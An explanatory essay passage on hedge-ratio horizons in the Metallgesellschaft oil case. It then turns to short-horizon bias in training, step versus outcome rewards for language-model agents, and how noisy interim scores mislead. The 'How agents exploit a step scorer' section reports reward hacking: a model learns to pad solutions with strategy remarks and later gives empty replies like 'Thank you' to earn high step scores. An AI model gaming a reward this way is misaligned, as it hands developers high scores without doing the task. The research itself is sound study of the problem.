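Mello and Parsons also put the right ratio near one half and regard the rest of the hedge as speculation. They cite the company's written plan, under which it aimed to profit from backwardation and priced the customers' contracts accordingly. In their view, the futures were a bet on the gap, and the deliveries partly hedged that bet. Culp and Miller accept that the company had this aim but deny that it was reckless. Commodity dealers rarely try to remove every risk, and a firm that knows a market well can reasonably keep the risks it understands best.

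### Wahrenburg's reconciliation

Wahrenburg noticed that the two sides were measuring different things. Culp and Miller measure how uncertain the total profit from all the deliveries is, while Edwards and Canter measure how much the value of the whole position may change over the next period. Both measures are reasonable, and both can be calculated from a single model.

Suppose a firm promises to deliver one barrel in three months. In the first month, the near futures price changes by N₁ and the price for delivery at the end of the third month changes by D₁. In the second month, these prices change by N₂ and D₂. The hedge ratios in the two months are h₁ and h₂. In the third month, the futures contract ends on the delivery date, so a hedge ratio of one removes all the remaining risk.

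Over the first month, the position changes in value by h₁N₁ − D₁. The variance of that change, which is its average squared distance from its mean, is

h₁² Var(N₁) − 2h₁ Cov(N₁, D₁) + Var(D₁)

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities move together. The expression is smallest at the one-period hedge ratio:

h₁ = Cov(N₁, D₁) / Var(N₁)

This is Edwards and Canter's ratio. A hedger who cares only about the final result has to add the second month, and faces the combined change h₁N₁ − D₁ + h₂N₂ − D₂. Minimising its variance gives the full-horizon ratio, again ignoring interest:

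h₁ = [Cov(N₁, D₁) + Cov(N₁, D₂) − h₂ Cov(N₁, N₂)] / Var(N₁)

The two new terms measure how this month's near price relates to next month's prices. If successive price changes are uncorrelated, both terms are zero and the two ratios are equal. A long-term hedger can then minimise risk one month at a time without losing anything. Culp and Miller's ratio of one follows if near and distant prices also always move together by equal amounts.

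Suppose instead that the distant price moves by half as much as the near price, and that after a $1 rise the near price falls back by 30 cents on average the next month, while the distant price has no such tendency. The hedger will hold 0.7 of a barrel in the second month. If the near price rises by $1 in the first month, the promise loses 50 cents at once, and the hedge can be expected to lose 0.7 × 30 = 21 cents in the second month. To cover both losses, the hedger needs 0.71 of a barrel in the first month. The one-period ratio, which makes the first month look as safe as possible, is only 0.5. Holding 0.71 adds risk in that month, but the second month tends to cancel it, so the final result is more certain.

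### Do oil prices behave this way?

In Wahrenburg's data, one day's price change says almost nothing about the next day's. Over 125 trading days, or about half a year, the correlation between successive changes in the crude oil price is about −0.33, so large moves tended to reverse in part. The estimated hedge ratio accordingly rises with the length of the interval over which he measures price changes:

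| Interval | Crude oil (18-month futures) | Heating oil (12-month futures) | Gasoline (12-month futures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 20 days | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 60 days | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 240 days | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Wahrenburg points out that a long-term investor can't simply hedge with these ratios, because a one-month contract expires long before 240 days have passed. The ratios also concern deliveries 12 or 18 months away, whereas many of the company's deliveries were five or ten years away.

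He therefore ran a second test on the final outcome. He simulated a contract to deliver a barrel of crude oil every month for five years, hedged it with one-month futures at actual historical prices, and added up the cash at the end. He repeated this for every monthly starting date from January 1984 to January 1990 and for many hedge ratios. The final results varied least with an initial ratio of 0.92. A full hedge was much less risky than no hedge, and clearly less risky than a half hedge. It also earned more on average, because crude oil had mostly been in backwardation.

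The 73 starting dates provide far less evidence than 73 independent tests would, because contracts that start a month apart share 59 of their 60 months. The eleven years of data contain only two five-year periods that don't overlap, too few to tell whether a ratio of 0.92 is better than, say, 0.75. The test shows that a ratio close to one would have worked well between 1984 and 1995, but not that it was the right choice for the ten years after 1993. Wahrenburg also asks for caution because of the short history.

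The evidence is firmer for one-year contracts, because the same records contain about eleven separate periods of that length. The best hedge ratio was 0.51 over a one-month horizon and 0.64 over the full year. It rose to 0.87 when Wahrenburg set the contract price equal to the oil price on the day of signing, instead of the futures price for the delivery date. It rose because low oil prices tend to recover. A company that agrees to sell at today's price when oil is cheap has made a bad deal on the day it signs, and a larger hedge makes up for some of the loss. Metallgesellschaft priced its contracts from futures for the following 12 months, so it was exposed to some of this risk. In the one-year test, the pricing method raised the ratio by 0.23 and the longer horizon raised it by only 0.13, so part of the 0.92 probably reflects how the contracts were priced.

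Chen, Lee and Shrestha (2004) separately found that short-run hedge ratios were significantly below one, rose with the hedging horizon, and came close to one in the long run. But a longer horizon can also call for a smaller hedge. Wahrenburg cites Kenneth Froot's work on investors who own foreign shares and hedge the currency, whose best hedge ratio is close to one over short periods and close to zero over many years. Whether the best ratio rises or falls with the horizon depends on how the relevant prices move over time, which has to be measured.

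### Was the company strong enough to wait?

Even a hedge that is sound over ten years has to survive the first year. Wahrenburg estimated the ten-day loss that the company would exceed only one time in a hundred, assuming that half the promised barrels were gasoline and half heating oil. Without a hedge, that loss was $200 million. With a hedge of one barrel for each barrel promised, it was between $136 million and $283 million, depending on whether the traders bought crude oil, heating oil or gasoline contracts, and company rules let them choose. The one-for-one hedge could therefore carry less short-term risk than no hedge, or much more.

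The parent had less than $700 million of equity. Rules then proposed for banks would have required equity of at least three times the ten-day figure. That would have allowed at most $233 million for the entire group, and oil was only one of its businesses. The estimate also understates the full hedge's risk, because it uses 12-month prices in place of prices for deliveries up to ten years away, which would have followed the futures less closely.

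A later simulation supports the company's side. In 1998 work described by Haddock, Nicolas Bollen and Robert Whaley fitted a model to futures prices from 1985 to 1991 and generated 5,000 possible ten-year histories. The programme made money in 99.9 per cent of them whatever the hedge ratio. With a one-for-one hedge, the expected profit was $4 billion, with a 33 per cent chance of being $1 billion short of cash at some point. But $4 billion is about $25 for each of the 160 million barrels, more than a barrel of crude cost in the summer of 1993. The sales margin was only $3 to $5 a barrel, so most of that profit must have come from favourable renewals of the futures, which the model projected from the earlier prices.

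In Haddock's own test on monthly prices from 1991 to 2001, none of 20 lower hedge ratios did significantly better than a full hedge. This is weak support for Metallgesellschaft's hedge, because the test pairs near-month futures with the current price of oil, and those two move almost together. The dispute was about deliveries years away, whose prices follow the near-month contract less closely. The test also evaluates each month separately, so it offers little evidence about Wahrenburg's longer horizon.

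### Hedging with more than one maturity

Arguing over a single hedge ratio assumes that the hedger uses only one kind of contract. Neuberger (1999), in *Hedging Long-Term Exposures with Multiple Short-Term Futures Contracts*, derives the best hedge when contracts of several maturities are available. This hedge does not depend on the hedger's risk aversion or, under certain conditions, on its expected return from holding futures. That would have removed much of the dispute over Metallgesellschaft, where each side's ratio was tied to its view of backwardation.

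To see why a second maturity helps, suppose that some shocks to the oil price are permanent and others fade. *Hedging Long-Dated Oil Futures and Options Using Short-Dated Securities* (2021) uses a model of this type. At its estimated rate of fading, a temporary shock that moves today's price by 1 per cent moves the one-year futures price by 0.55 per cent, the two-year price by 0.30 per cent and the five-year price by 0.05 per cent. A permanent shock moves all of them by 1 per cent. For each $1 of oil promised in five years, the hedger can buy about $2 of two-year futures and sell about $1 of one-year futures:

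- after a permanent 1 per cent rise, the hedge gains 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 cent
- after a temporary 1 per cent rise, it gains 2 × 0.30 − 1 × 0.55 = 0.05 cents

Both match the change in the promise's value. No single contract could do that, because a hedge ratio that suits permanent price shocks is far too large for temporary ones.

On oil prices from 2007 to 2017, the average error of this hedge was close to zero, but the researchers had chosen the rate of fading after the fact to minimize it. The spread of the errors, which is more telling, grew with the maturity of the promise. The errors were also measured from one day to the next, so it is unclear how far they would cancel or accumulate over several years.

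*Hedging long-term commodity risk* (2003) tested a two-maturity hedge on data not used to design it. Over 24 months, the hedge left 77 per cent less variance than a simple hedge for crude oil, 47 per cent less for orange juice and 84 per cent less for lumber. For crude oil, that roughly halves the typical error. Such a hedge might have been hard to build for 154 million barrels in 1993, when contracts beyond 18 months were little traded. But the results do show that much of the risk in a rolling hedge comes from relying on the nearest contract alone.

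On this evidence, the company's hedge ratio was defensible as protection for the final result, though there is little evidence that it was the best ratio. The programme as a whole was reckless because it tripled in size within nine months, depended on a price pattern that had not held in other markets, and could produce short-term losses that were very large relative to the parent's equity. The way the board ended it probably made things worse.

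### When one week's change predicts the next

A developer who scores an agent every week faces the same choice of horizon. Suppose the reward for the shop agent is the weekly change in a prediction of its year-end balance. A clearance sale raises the prediction by $500, but the prediction falls by $300 on average the next week because customers have stocked up. A better delivery schedule raises the prediction by a lasting $300. An agent trained to maximize only the next week's reward would learn to hold the sale, while one trained to maximize total reward would choose the schedule, because the sale's net gain averages only $200.

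The prediction is at fault, because an accurate one would have accounted for the $300 drop from the start, and its later changes would have averaged zero. A developer can therefore check past runs for rises in the prediction that tend to reverse. Wahrenburg's oil prices suggest checking over long intervals as well as short ones, because the reversal was clear over half a year but barely visible in the daily changes. A prediction that passes this check could still be wrong, since one that never changes would also pass.

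Hedgers have a further problem, which arises for agents only if the developer wants steady results as well as good ones. Weekly average gains can simply be added together, but the total risk also depends on how the weeks are correlated. If two weekly results each have a standard deviation of $100 and are uncorrelated, their total has a standard deviation of about $141. If their correlation is −0.5, it is only $100. An agent penalised for each week's swings might spend money to smooth out swings that would have offset each other, just as a one-month hedger would choose half a barrel where 0.71 gives the safer final result. To reward steadiness over the year, the developer has to measure how much the year-end balance varies across whole runs.

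## When does rewarding short-term progress train worse long-term performance?

The clearest measurements of this problem come from tuning a neural network's learning rate, which involves no agent. At each step of training, a program tests the network on a few examples and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments, and a poor choice can ruin the training. Some researchers automate the choice by training the network repeatedly and shifting the learning rate towards whatever gave the lowest loss. This takes thousands of runs, so each run can last only a few hundred steps, although the finished network will train for many thousands.

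In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) found that learning rates chosen this way are much too small. They called this short-horizon bias and explained it with a model simple enough to solve exactly.

### Why a small learning rate looks better at first

In the model, called the noisy quadratic, the loss is like height in a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Training should end at the lowest point, but the program sees that point only through noise, so each step aims at a randomly misplaced version of it. Take one direction with curvature h (large across the valley, small along it). If A is the average squared distance from the lowest point and σ² is the variance of the misplacement, a step with learning rate α changes A to

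A′ = (1 − αh)²A + α²h²σ²

The first term is what remains of the old distance, and the second is new error from the noise. The direction contributes ½hA to the loss, apart from a constant.

Suppose the curvature is 1 across the valley and 0.01 along it, and that noise with variance 1 affects only the steep direction. The steep direction starts with a loss of 0.5 and the shallow one with a loss of 1. The total loss then develops as follows:

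| Steps | Learning rate 1 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.48 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The small rate soon removes most of the loss across the valley but barely moves along it. The large rate keeps bouncing between the steep sides as it moves down the valley floor. If the program then cuts the large rate to 0.1 for 20 more steps, the bouncing dies away and the loss falls to 0.05, while the run that used 0.1 throughout is still at 0.67. A developer who compared the two runs at step 10, or stopped the weaker one there, would have rejected the better schedule.

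The drops in loss at each step add up to the total drop, so these interim scores pass the cancelling test. But the current loss is a poor value estimate. Removing half a point of loss across the valley takes about twenty steps, no matter when the program starts, while removing half a point along the floor takes many more. Both lower the loss by the same amount, so a learner that looks only a few steps ahead chooses the quicker one.

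In a version with 1,000 directions and 250 steps, a schedule tuned for final loss reached a loss of 4.25. A schedule that chose the best learning rate and momentum (how much of each adjustment carries over into the next) one step at a time ended at 63.86. The schedule tuned for final loss made hardly any progress in the steepest directions for the first 50 steps, then lowered its learning rate and made progress in all of them.

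The short-sighted choice is still the best in two cases. The first is when every direction has the same curvature and noise, because a smaller A now then always means a smaller A later. In this case, the best learning rate at each step without momentum is A / (h(A + σ²)), whatever the horizon. The second is when there is no noise. Choosing the learning rate and momentum one step at a time then gives the lowest loss any schedule could reach at each step. The bias occurs only when there is both noise and unequal curvature, and most neural networks have both.

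Wu and colleagues then trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and tuned how fast its learning rate should fall. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned on 100-step runs had a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the schedule tuned on the full length. The gap in mistakes was smaller, but even the schedule tuned on 1,000-step runs made noticeably more mistakes on new examples than the one tuned on the full length. The researchers also warn that better tuning software would make matters worse, because it would find the learning rate that is best for 100 steps, whereas weaker software can get stuck at a reasonable rate by luck.

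### Feedback that points the wrong way

Short-term feedback can worsen long-term performance even when it is added up over consecutive windows covering a full-length run, so that the late stages count too. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used this approach to tune the learning rate of Adam, a standard training method, over 10,000 steps. They started close to the best value, but training with short windows lowered the learning rate, moving it further from that value, and the results got worse. The summed feedback tended to point in the opposite direction from the true long-run effect.

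Adding up feedback from separate windows fails when a change helps the window it happens in but harms later ones. The feedback from each window then favors the change, because the harm it causes in later windows isn't traced back to it. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) demonstrates this on a test called influence balancing, which has a single adjustable number. Training with windows of 1 or 10 steps failed to converge, and windows of 100 steps were needed to move the number in the right direction.

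Longer windows reduce the bias but create another problem. Metz and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps at each of 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with all randomness held fixed. The runs began almost identically but ended with drastically different networks. When the result depends so erratically on a setting, the feedback from a long run can be extremely large but nearly useless.

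### Carrying information from one window to the next

Vicol and colleagues' fix, persistent evolution strategies, keeps the short windows but carries information from one to the next. Evolution strategies make random changes to a setting, then shift it towards the changes that went with better results. In the ordinary windowed version, the program credits each window's result to that window's change. In the persistent version, each copy of the process continues from where it stopped, and the program credits each window's result to the sum of all the changes that copy has received so far.

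Suppose our shop sells at a discount. Each extra point of discount adds $3 to profit in the month it applies and takes $8 off the next month's, because customers have stocked up. Over two months, a discount held one point higher changes profit by 3 + 3 − 8 = −$2. The program nudges the discount up or down by one point each month:

| Nudges | Profit change, month 1 | Profit change, month 2 | Windowed credit | Persistent credit |
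|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +3 | −5 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 10 = −7 |
| +1, −1 | +3 | −11 | 3 + 11 = +14 | 3 + 0 = +3 |
| −1, +1 | −3 | +11 | 3 + 11 = +14 | 3 + 0 = +3 |
| −1, −1 | −3 | +5 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 10 = −7 |
| Average | | | +6 | −2 |

The windowed method would raise the discount. The persistent method gives the correct answer, −2, because it multiplies the second month's profit by both nudges and so includes the first nudge's delayed effect.

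On Wu and colleagues' digit-recognition task, with 5,000 training steps, the ordinary method settled on a poor learning-rate schedule when it used windows of 10 or 100 steps. The persistent method found the right schedule. The persistent method also trained a simulated swimmer from partial runs, where the ordinary method failed, and did about as well as the ordinary method did from full runs.

The method has drawbacks. Carrying more nudges can add noise, and in one test the noise first fell and then grew in proportion to the number of windows. The memory also goes slightly out of date whenever the program changes the setting, so the changes have to be small. Finally, the method doesn't predict anything. It counts the $8 loss in month 2, after the loss has happened, so a developer can adjust the agent during a year-long run but has to wait until December to learn December's results.

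Assigning credit correctly does little to improve performance at stages that training seldom reaches. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) used persistent evolution strategies with 50-step windows to train learned optimizers, which are small networks that determine how to adjust other networks. Normally every run starts from a fresh network, so the optimizer gets most of its practice on the early stages. Huang and colleagues saved the state where each run had reached its lowest loss, just before it stalled or went wrong, and started 80 per cent of later runs from a saved state.

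On its own this made training unstable, because the optimizer encountered the hard late stages before it could handle the early ones. The researchers therefore had it imitate a hand-designed optimizer at first, then gradually relaxed this requirement. With both changes, a simple learned optimizer trained an image classifier to 75.2 per cent accuracy, up from 32.1 per cent. AdamW, a widely used hand-designed optimizer, reached 74.0 per cent. A stronger learned optimizer improved only from 75.9 to 76.4 per cent. In a separate test on a small language model, imitation alone improved results greatly, and adding the saved states improved them further, mostly late in training.

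### A case where short windows did little harm

In *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training*, Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues (2021) tuned the settings of pre-training, the long first stage in which a network learns from general data before it specialises. In one experiment they adjusted the weights on 5,000 training tasks about proteins, basing each adjustment on only ten steps of pre-training and one step of specialisation. The network's score on the final tasks rose from 74.7 to 78.6, where guessing would score 50. The researchers checked for short-horizon bias and concluded that it was not a significant concern.

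This is consistent with the learning-rate results. The researchers' calculation assumes that pre-training has converged, meaning that further steps hardly change the network. At that point, changing the task weights changes where training ends up, and a short window is enough to show the direction. A learning rate mainly affects how training gets there, and the researchers say their method can't tune learning rates. In the shop, a month's accounts might be a fair guide to the effect of a small price change once trade has settled, but a bad guide during the opening months.

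### When success is too rare to learn from

The learning-rate tuners received plenty of misleading feedback, whereas a language-model agent that trains on outcomes alone can receive correct feedback that almost never arrives. If an agent gets each action right 90 per cent of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it succeeds in 59 per cent of 5-action tasks but only 21 per cent of 15-action tasks. When every run in a group fails, the rewards are equal, so comparing them gives GRPO no learning signal. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) reports this pattern on Sudoku, where the reward differences an agent could learn from shrank as the shortest solution grew from 5 moves to 15.

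Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of length in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* by building tasks that required the same rules and reasoning and differed only in the number of actions. Length alone made training severely unstable. Training was steadier and results were better when they let the agent bundle several actions into one or split the goal into subgoals. Agents trained on the shortened tasks also did better on longer versions without further training.

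In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model learned 4-step tasks perfectly from examples of correct actions, but then completed only 25 per cent of 8-step tasks and none of the 16-step ones. Accumulated mistakes don't fully explain the failure. Even when the researchers supplied a correct history, the model chose the right action in stages after the fourth only 69 per cent of the time in 8-step tasks and 50 per cent in 16-step tasks. The later stages evidently required something the short tasks had not taught.

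In one simulated task in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026), it took more than 12 million runs to observe a single success. The paper also analyzes a task with n stages, each of which the agent passes with probability p if it has passed all the earlier ones. If the developer rewards only finishing, the training update's signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). For p = ½ and n = 24, that factor is 1/4,096, and about one run in 17 million succeeds. If the developer instead rewards each stage as the agent passes it, the ratio shrinks no faster than 1/log n under the theorem's conditions.

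*h1* (2025) proves a related result in another simplified model. When training uses full-length tasks with an outcome reward, the number of runs needed per update grows exponentially with task length. Starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them avoids this growth and is equivalent to rewarding every step. Both results assume that each stage can be checked reliably, which is easy for a chain of calculations but hard for a business plan.

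### Partial credit for a travel plan

The need for interim rewards is less clear when the agent already succeeds fairly often. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, compared rewards on TravelPlanner, a test in which an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and then writes an itinerary. The itinerary has to be sensible and has to meet the user's requirements, such as a budget. The researchers used four rewards:

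- partial credit for every check the itinerary passes, plus bonuses for passing all the checks of one kind and for complete success
- the bonuses only, which is a partly sparse reward
- success only
- partial credit early in training, changing later to success only

All four come at the end of a run, so this is a test of partial credit for a finished plan and says little about rewarding each step. The researchers also tried the trained agents on unfamiliar work, answering factual questions with the help of a Wikipedia search. The results are percentages, for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters:

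| Reward | Trips, 1.5B | Trips, 3B | Trips, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| Partial credit | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Bonuses only | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| Success only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| Partial, then success | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

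The researchers conclude that small models need staged guidance, that the largest does best with partial credit, and that rewarding only success is not enough. The last claim is stronger than the figures support. Success-only reward came within 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points of the best result at the three model sizes. With 1,000 test trips, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the sampling of trips alone, and differences between training runs would add to that.

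The outcome reward probably did so well because the starting models had already learned from examples of successful plans. Even the smallest model succeeded 6.9 per cent of the time, which gives roughly a 44 per cent chance of at least one success in a group of eight runs, if all trips are equally hard. The largest model's chance was about 83 per cent. When the researchers trained the middle-sized model only on hard trips, where successes were much rarer, its final success rate was 25.9 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent when they used a mixture of easy and hard trips. This happened even though its reward included partial credit early on.

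After training with partial credit, the largest model's score on unfamiliar questions fell from 41.9 to 36.7 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the detailed rewards, which they say taught the model TravelPlanner's particular format at the expense of general search skills. But success-only reward also lowered the score, to 38.7, and the bonuses raised it slightly, so the amount of detail can't be the whole explanation. The smallest model gives developers the clearest reason to test outside the training task, because the reward that worked best for planning trips worked worst for answering questions.

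### How agents exploit a step scorer

Rewards for individual steps often come from a process reward model, which can be wrong. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used one to train language models to solve mathematics problems. When they rewarded each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, training collapsed at about the 25th update. By the 80th, the model's average on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to around 30 per cent. The reward model gave high scores to steps in which the model thought about how to approach a problem, so the model learned to write those steps instead of solving the problem.

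Cheng and colleagues instead value a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to a sensible remark about strategy, 0.8 to a correct calculation and −0.8 to a wrong one.

| Solution | Sum of scores | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 remarks, 3 correct calculations | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 remarks, 2 correct calculations, 1 wrong | 3.5 | −0.8 |
| 10 remarks, no answer | 9.0 | 0.9 |

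When step scores are summed, each extra remark adds another 0.9, much as each lap earned the circling bicycle more points. Under the weakest-step rule, extra remarks earn nothing, and a single error gives the whole solution a low score. The rule also neither rewards nor penalizes steps after the weakest one, but it penalizes the earlier steps along with the weakest one for leading to it.

But the third row, a response with nothing to criticise, still scores highest, although its advantage over an honest attempt is now only 0.1. At about the 270th update in training, the model began to exploit this kind of loophole by giving empty replies or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The scorer rated these highly because it reads each step without any information about whether another follows. This happened in every experiment that relied on the step scorer alone.

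Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable under the weakest-step rule, but the summed version collapsed just as early as it had without the reward. With the weakest-step rule, the added reward raised the average test score to 53.3. Cheng and colleagues report 49.3 for the step scorer alone, but the five results in their table average 48.3, the same as for training on checked answers only. Nearly all the gain from combining the two came from one 40-question test, so the evidence for greater stability is stronger than the evidence for greater skill. Training with step scores was faster, reaching the same accuracy in about 30 per cent of the updates needed with checked answers alone.

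A developer can also make the interim reward conditional on the result. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes a search agent that gets a limited bonus for using its tools, but only in runs whose final answer earns some reward. Pointless searches therefore earn the agent nothing in a failed run, though it may still make a few in a successful one, up to the limit on the bonus.

### What decided whether step rewards helped

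Fu and colleagues compared several rewards on artificial mathematics problems whose length they could control. One step reward came from a language model that judged whether each segment of the reasoning was logically consistent. Another, progressive point matching, used a judge to count how many intermediate results from a reference solution the agent had reached, and rewarded each increase. After equal amounts of training, the success rates in per cent were:

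| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Points reached, credited to the whole run | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points reached, credited by segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

At length 8, rewarding only the final answer was enough for the agent to learn, and crediting progress by segment did slightly worse. At length 16, rewarding only the final answer barely worked, while rewarding progress raised the success rate four- or fivefold. Rewarding consistency did not help at any length and did harm at length 8. An agent can write many valid statements that bring it no closer to the answer. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the judge that counted progress also had the reference solution, but Cheng and colleagues' armchair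 strategists failed in the same way.

Counting reference points can also give misleading scores, because the reference solution may not take the best route. Suppose it has ten points, the last being the answer. One run reaches the first nine and then fails. Another takes a shortcut, reaching only two of the first nine before getting the answer. A simple count gives the failed run 9 and the successful run 3. Fu and colleagues correct this by also counting any point that later progress has made unnecessary, so a run that reaches the answer by any route scores 10.

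The total reward is then highest for a run that reaches the answer. If some policy reaches the answer practically every time, the best policy is also the same as under an outcome reward. Otherwise, it may not be. Suppose finishing earns ten points. A strategy that always earns nine points without finishing averages 9, while one that finishes half the time and otherwise earns two averages 6, so the reward favors the strategy that never finishes. Grześ found the same fault in tasks with several exits. The reward leaves a positive potential on runs that end in failure, which the researchers do deliberately here because partial credit makes learning possible when nearly every run fails.

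The length of the training runs can also make a model short-sighted again. On problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, Fu and colleagues trained one model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) and another with a limit of about 4,000, then tested both with 16,000. The model trained with the 4,000-token limit did better. The other had learned to guess an answer early and stop, probably because a guess within 8,000 tokens sometimes earned a reward. No run with the 4,000-token limit ever reached a correct answer, so that model could earn more reward only by making progress.

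Across these experiments, step rewards helped most when the agent almost never reached the result on its own and the score measured how much of the task remained. They made performance worse when the agent could raise the score without getting closer to the result, or when the harm from an early gain came after the window ended. The shop agent has little need for step rewards, because every run ends with some balance and the developer can rank even the poor runs. An agent that must win a single large contract by December needs them more, because most of its early runs would end without a contract and the developer would have no results to compare.

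## How far do volatile interim scores mislead?

A volatile score can be right on average and still be far off on any one occasion. Averaging more scores reduces the error, but collecting enough of them can take much longer than a developer has. A biased score is wrong on average, so collecting more scores doesn't help. For example, the ten-step test of a learning rate would favour the small rate however often a developer repeated it.

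Suppose one shop agent earns on average $50 a week more than another, and the weekly gap between their profits has a standard deviation of $400. After four weeks the better agent should be $200 ahead, but the standard deviation of the total gap is $800, so the worse agent leads about 40 per cent of the time. After a year, the worse agent still leads about 18 per cent of the time.

### Why scoring more often doesn't reveal skill sooner

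Daily scores would not settle the matter any faster. Merton (1980) proved this for share prices in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, and the argument applies to any running total that drifts upwards in random steps.

Suppose an agent's balance grows by μ a year on average, with a yearly volatility (standard deviation) of σ, and that gains in separate periods are independent. A developer watches for h years and records n gains. The kth gain is

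Xₖ = μ(h/n) + σ√(h/n) εₖ

where εₖ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. To estimate μ, the developer adds up the gains and divides by the time:

(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ)/h = (last balance − first balance)/h

The balances in between cancel. The variance of this estimate is σ²/h, which does not contain n. Dividing an estimate by its standard error gives a t-statistic, and researchers commonly treat a value of 2 as the least that counts as evidence against luck. Here it is, on average,

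t = (μ/σ)√h

If the agent's yearly edge is half its yearly volatility, t reaches 2 when √h = 4, which takes 16 years. For an edge of $5,000 and a volatility of $10,000, the sums work out the same at any frequency:

| Scores over 16 years | Average score | Standard deviation of one score | Standard error of the yearly edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 yearly | $5,000 | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| 832 weekly | $96 | $1,387 | $2,500 |
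| 5,840 daily | $14 | $523 | $2,500 |

After 16 years, this agent has only a 50 per cent chance of reaching 2, because luck is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. For an 80 per cent chance, it would need about 32 years. Merton's data covered 52 years of American share prices, in which the market beat Treasury bills by an average of 0.655 per cent a month, with a standard deviation of 5.881 per cent. Those figures are consistent with a true average advantage over Treasury bills of anywhere from about 2 to 13 per cent a year.

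Frequent scores do help measure volatility. Merton calculates that the standard error of a variance estimate is about nineteen times larger with yearly data than with daily data. A developer can therefore learn within months how volatile an agent is, and use that to work out how many years a fair test would take.

Many independent short runs can substitute for one long run. Sixteen simulated shops with separate customers provide as much evidence in one year as a single shop does in sixteen. But sixteen copies of a trading agent in the same market would provide much less evidence, because they would share most of their good and bad luck.

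### Judging one decision

Frequent scores can still make it much easier to judge a single decision. Suppose each week of a 50-week run adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $100. In week 10 of some runs, the agent puts up a sign that raises that week's profit by $100 and has no later effect. Comparing week 10's profits takes eight runs with the sign and eight without to get an average t-statistic of 2. Comparing final balances takes 400 runs of each kind, because the final balance includes the noise from all 50 weeks.

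Merton's result still holds, because an estimate of overall skill has to add up all fifty weeks and their noise. The developer can judge the sign from just one of those weeks. An agent can therefore learn which actions work long before anyone can tell whether it is better than its rival.

This advantage depends on the effect appearing in full in the next score. The savings from the new supplier arrive over 49 weeks, along with the noise from those weeks. A value estimate counts the savings earlier but adds its own errors. If each week's estimate has an independent error of $1,000, the change from one week to the next has an error of about $1,400, although nearly all of this cancels when the changes are added up over the whole run.

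### When one lucky try earns too much credit

Training often judges a decision on very few tries. GiGPO, a refinement of GRPO, credits single steps as well as the whole run. It finds points where several runs of a task reached the same state and compares the results that followed each run's next action. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* that this step-level credit can be unreliable.

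In one example, eight runs reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. One takes action B and succeeds. GiGPO subtracts the average result from each run's result and divides by the standard deviation. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. B's credit is therefore +0.38, while A's averages −0.05, so B gets more step-level credit than A based on a single try.

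During training, such cases rose from 9 to 28 per cent of the states that GiGPO compared. As the agent improved, in most states it came to favour one action and only occasionally tried others. Its rewards oscillated late in training.

Li and colleagues correct for this by pulling each action's average towards the average for the state:

adjusted average = (n × action's average + κ × state's average) / (n + κ)

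Here n is the number of tries and κ sets the strength of the pull. The method, called ECPO, uses κ = 2, which lowers B's success rate from 100 to 92 per cent and barely changes A's from 86. ECPO also gives less weight to a state if runs that took the same action there ended very differently, since luck then mattered more than the action.

They tested it on simulated household chores and online shopping, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs, were:

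| Task and model | GRPO | GiGPO | ECPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chores, 1.5B | 72.8 | 87.5 | 92.7 |
| Chores, 7B | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| Shopping, 1.5B | 52.6 | 64.6 | 71.9 |
| Shopping, 7B | 66.1 | 72.4 | 74.7 |

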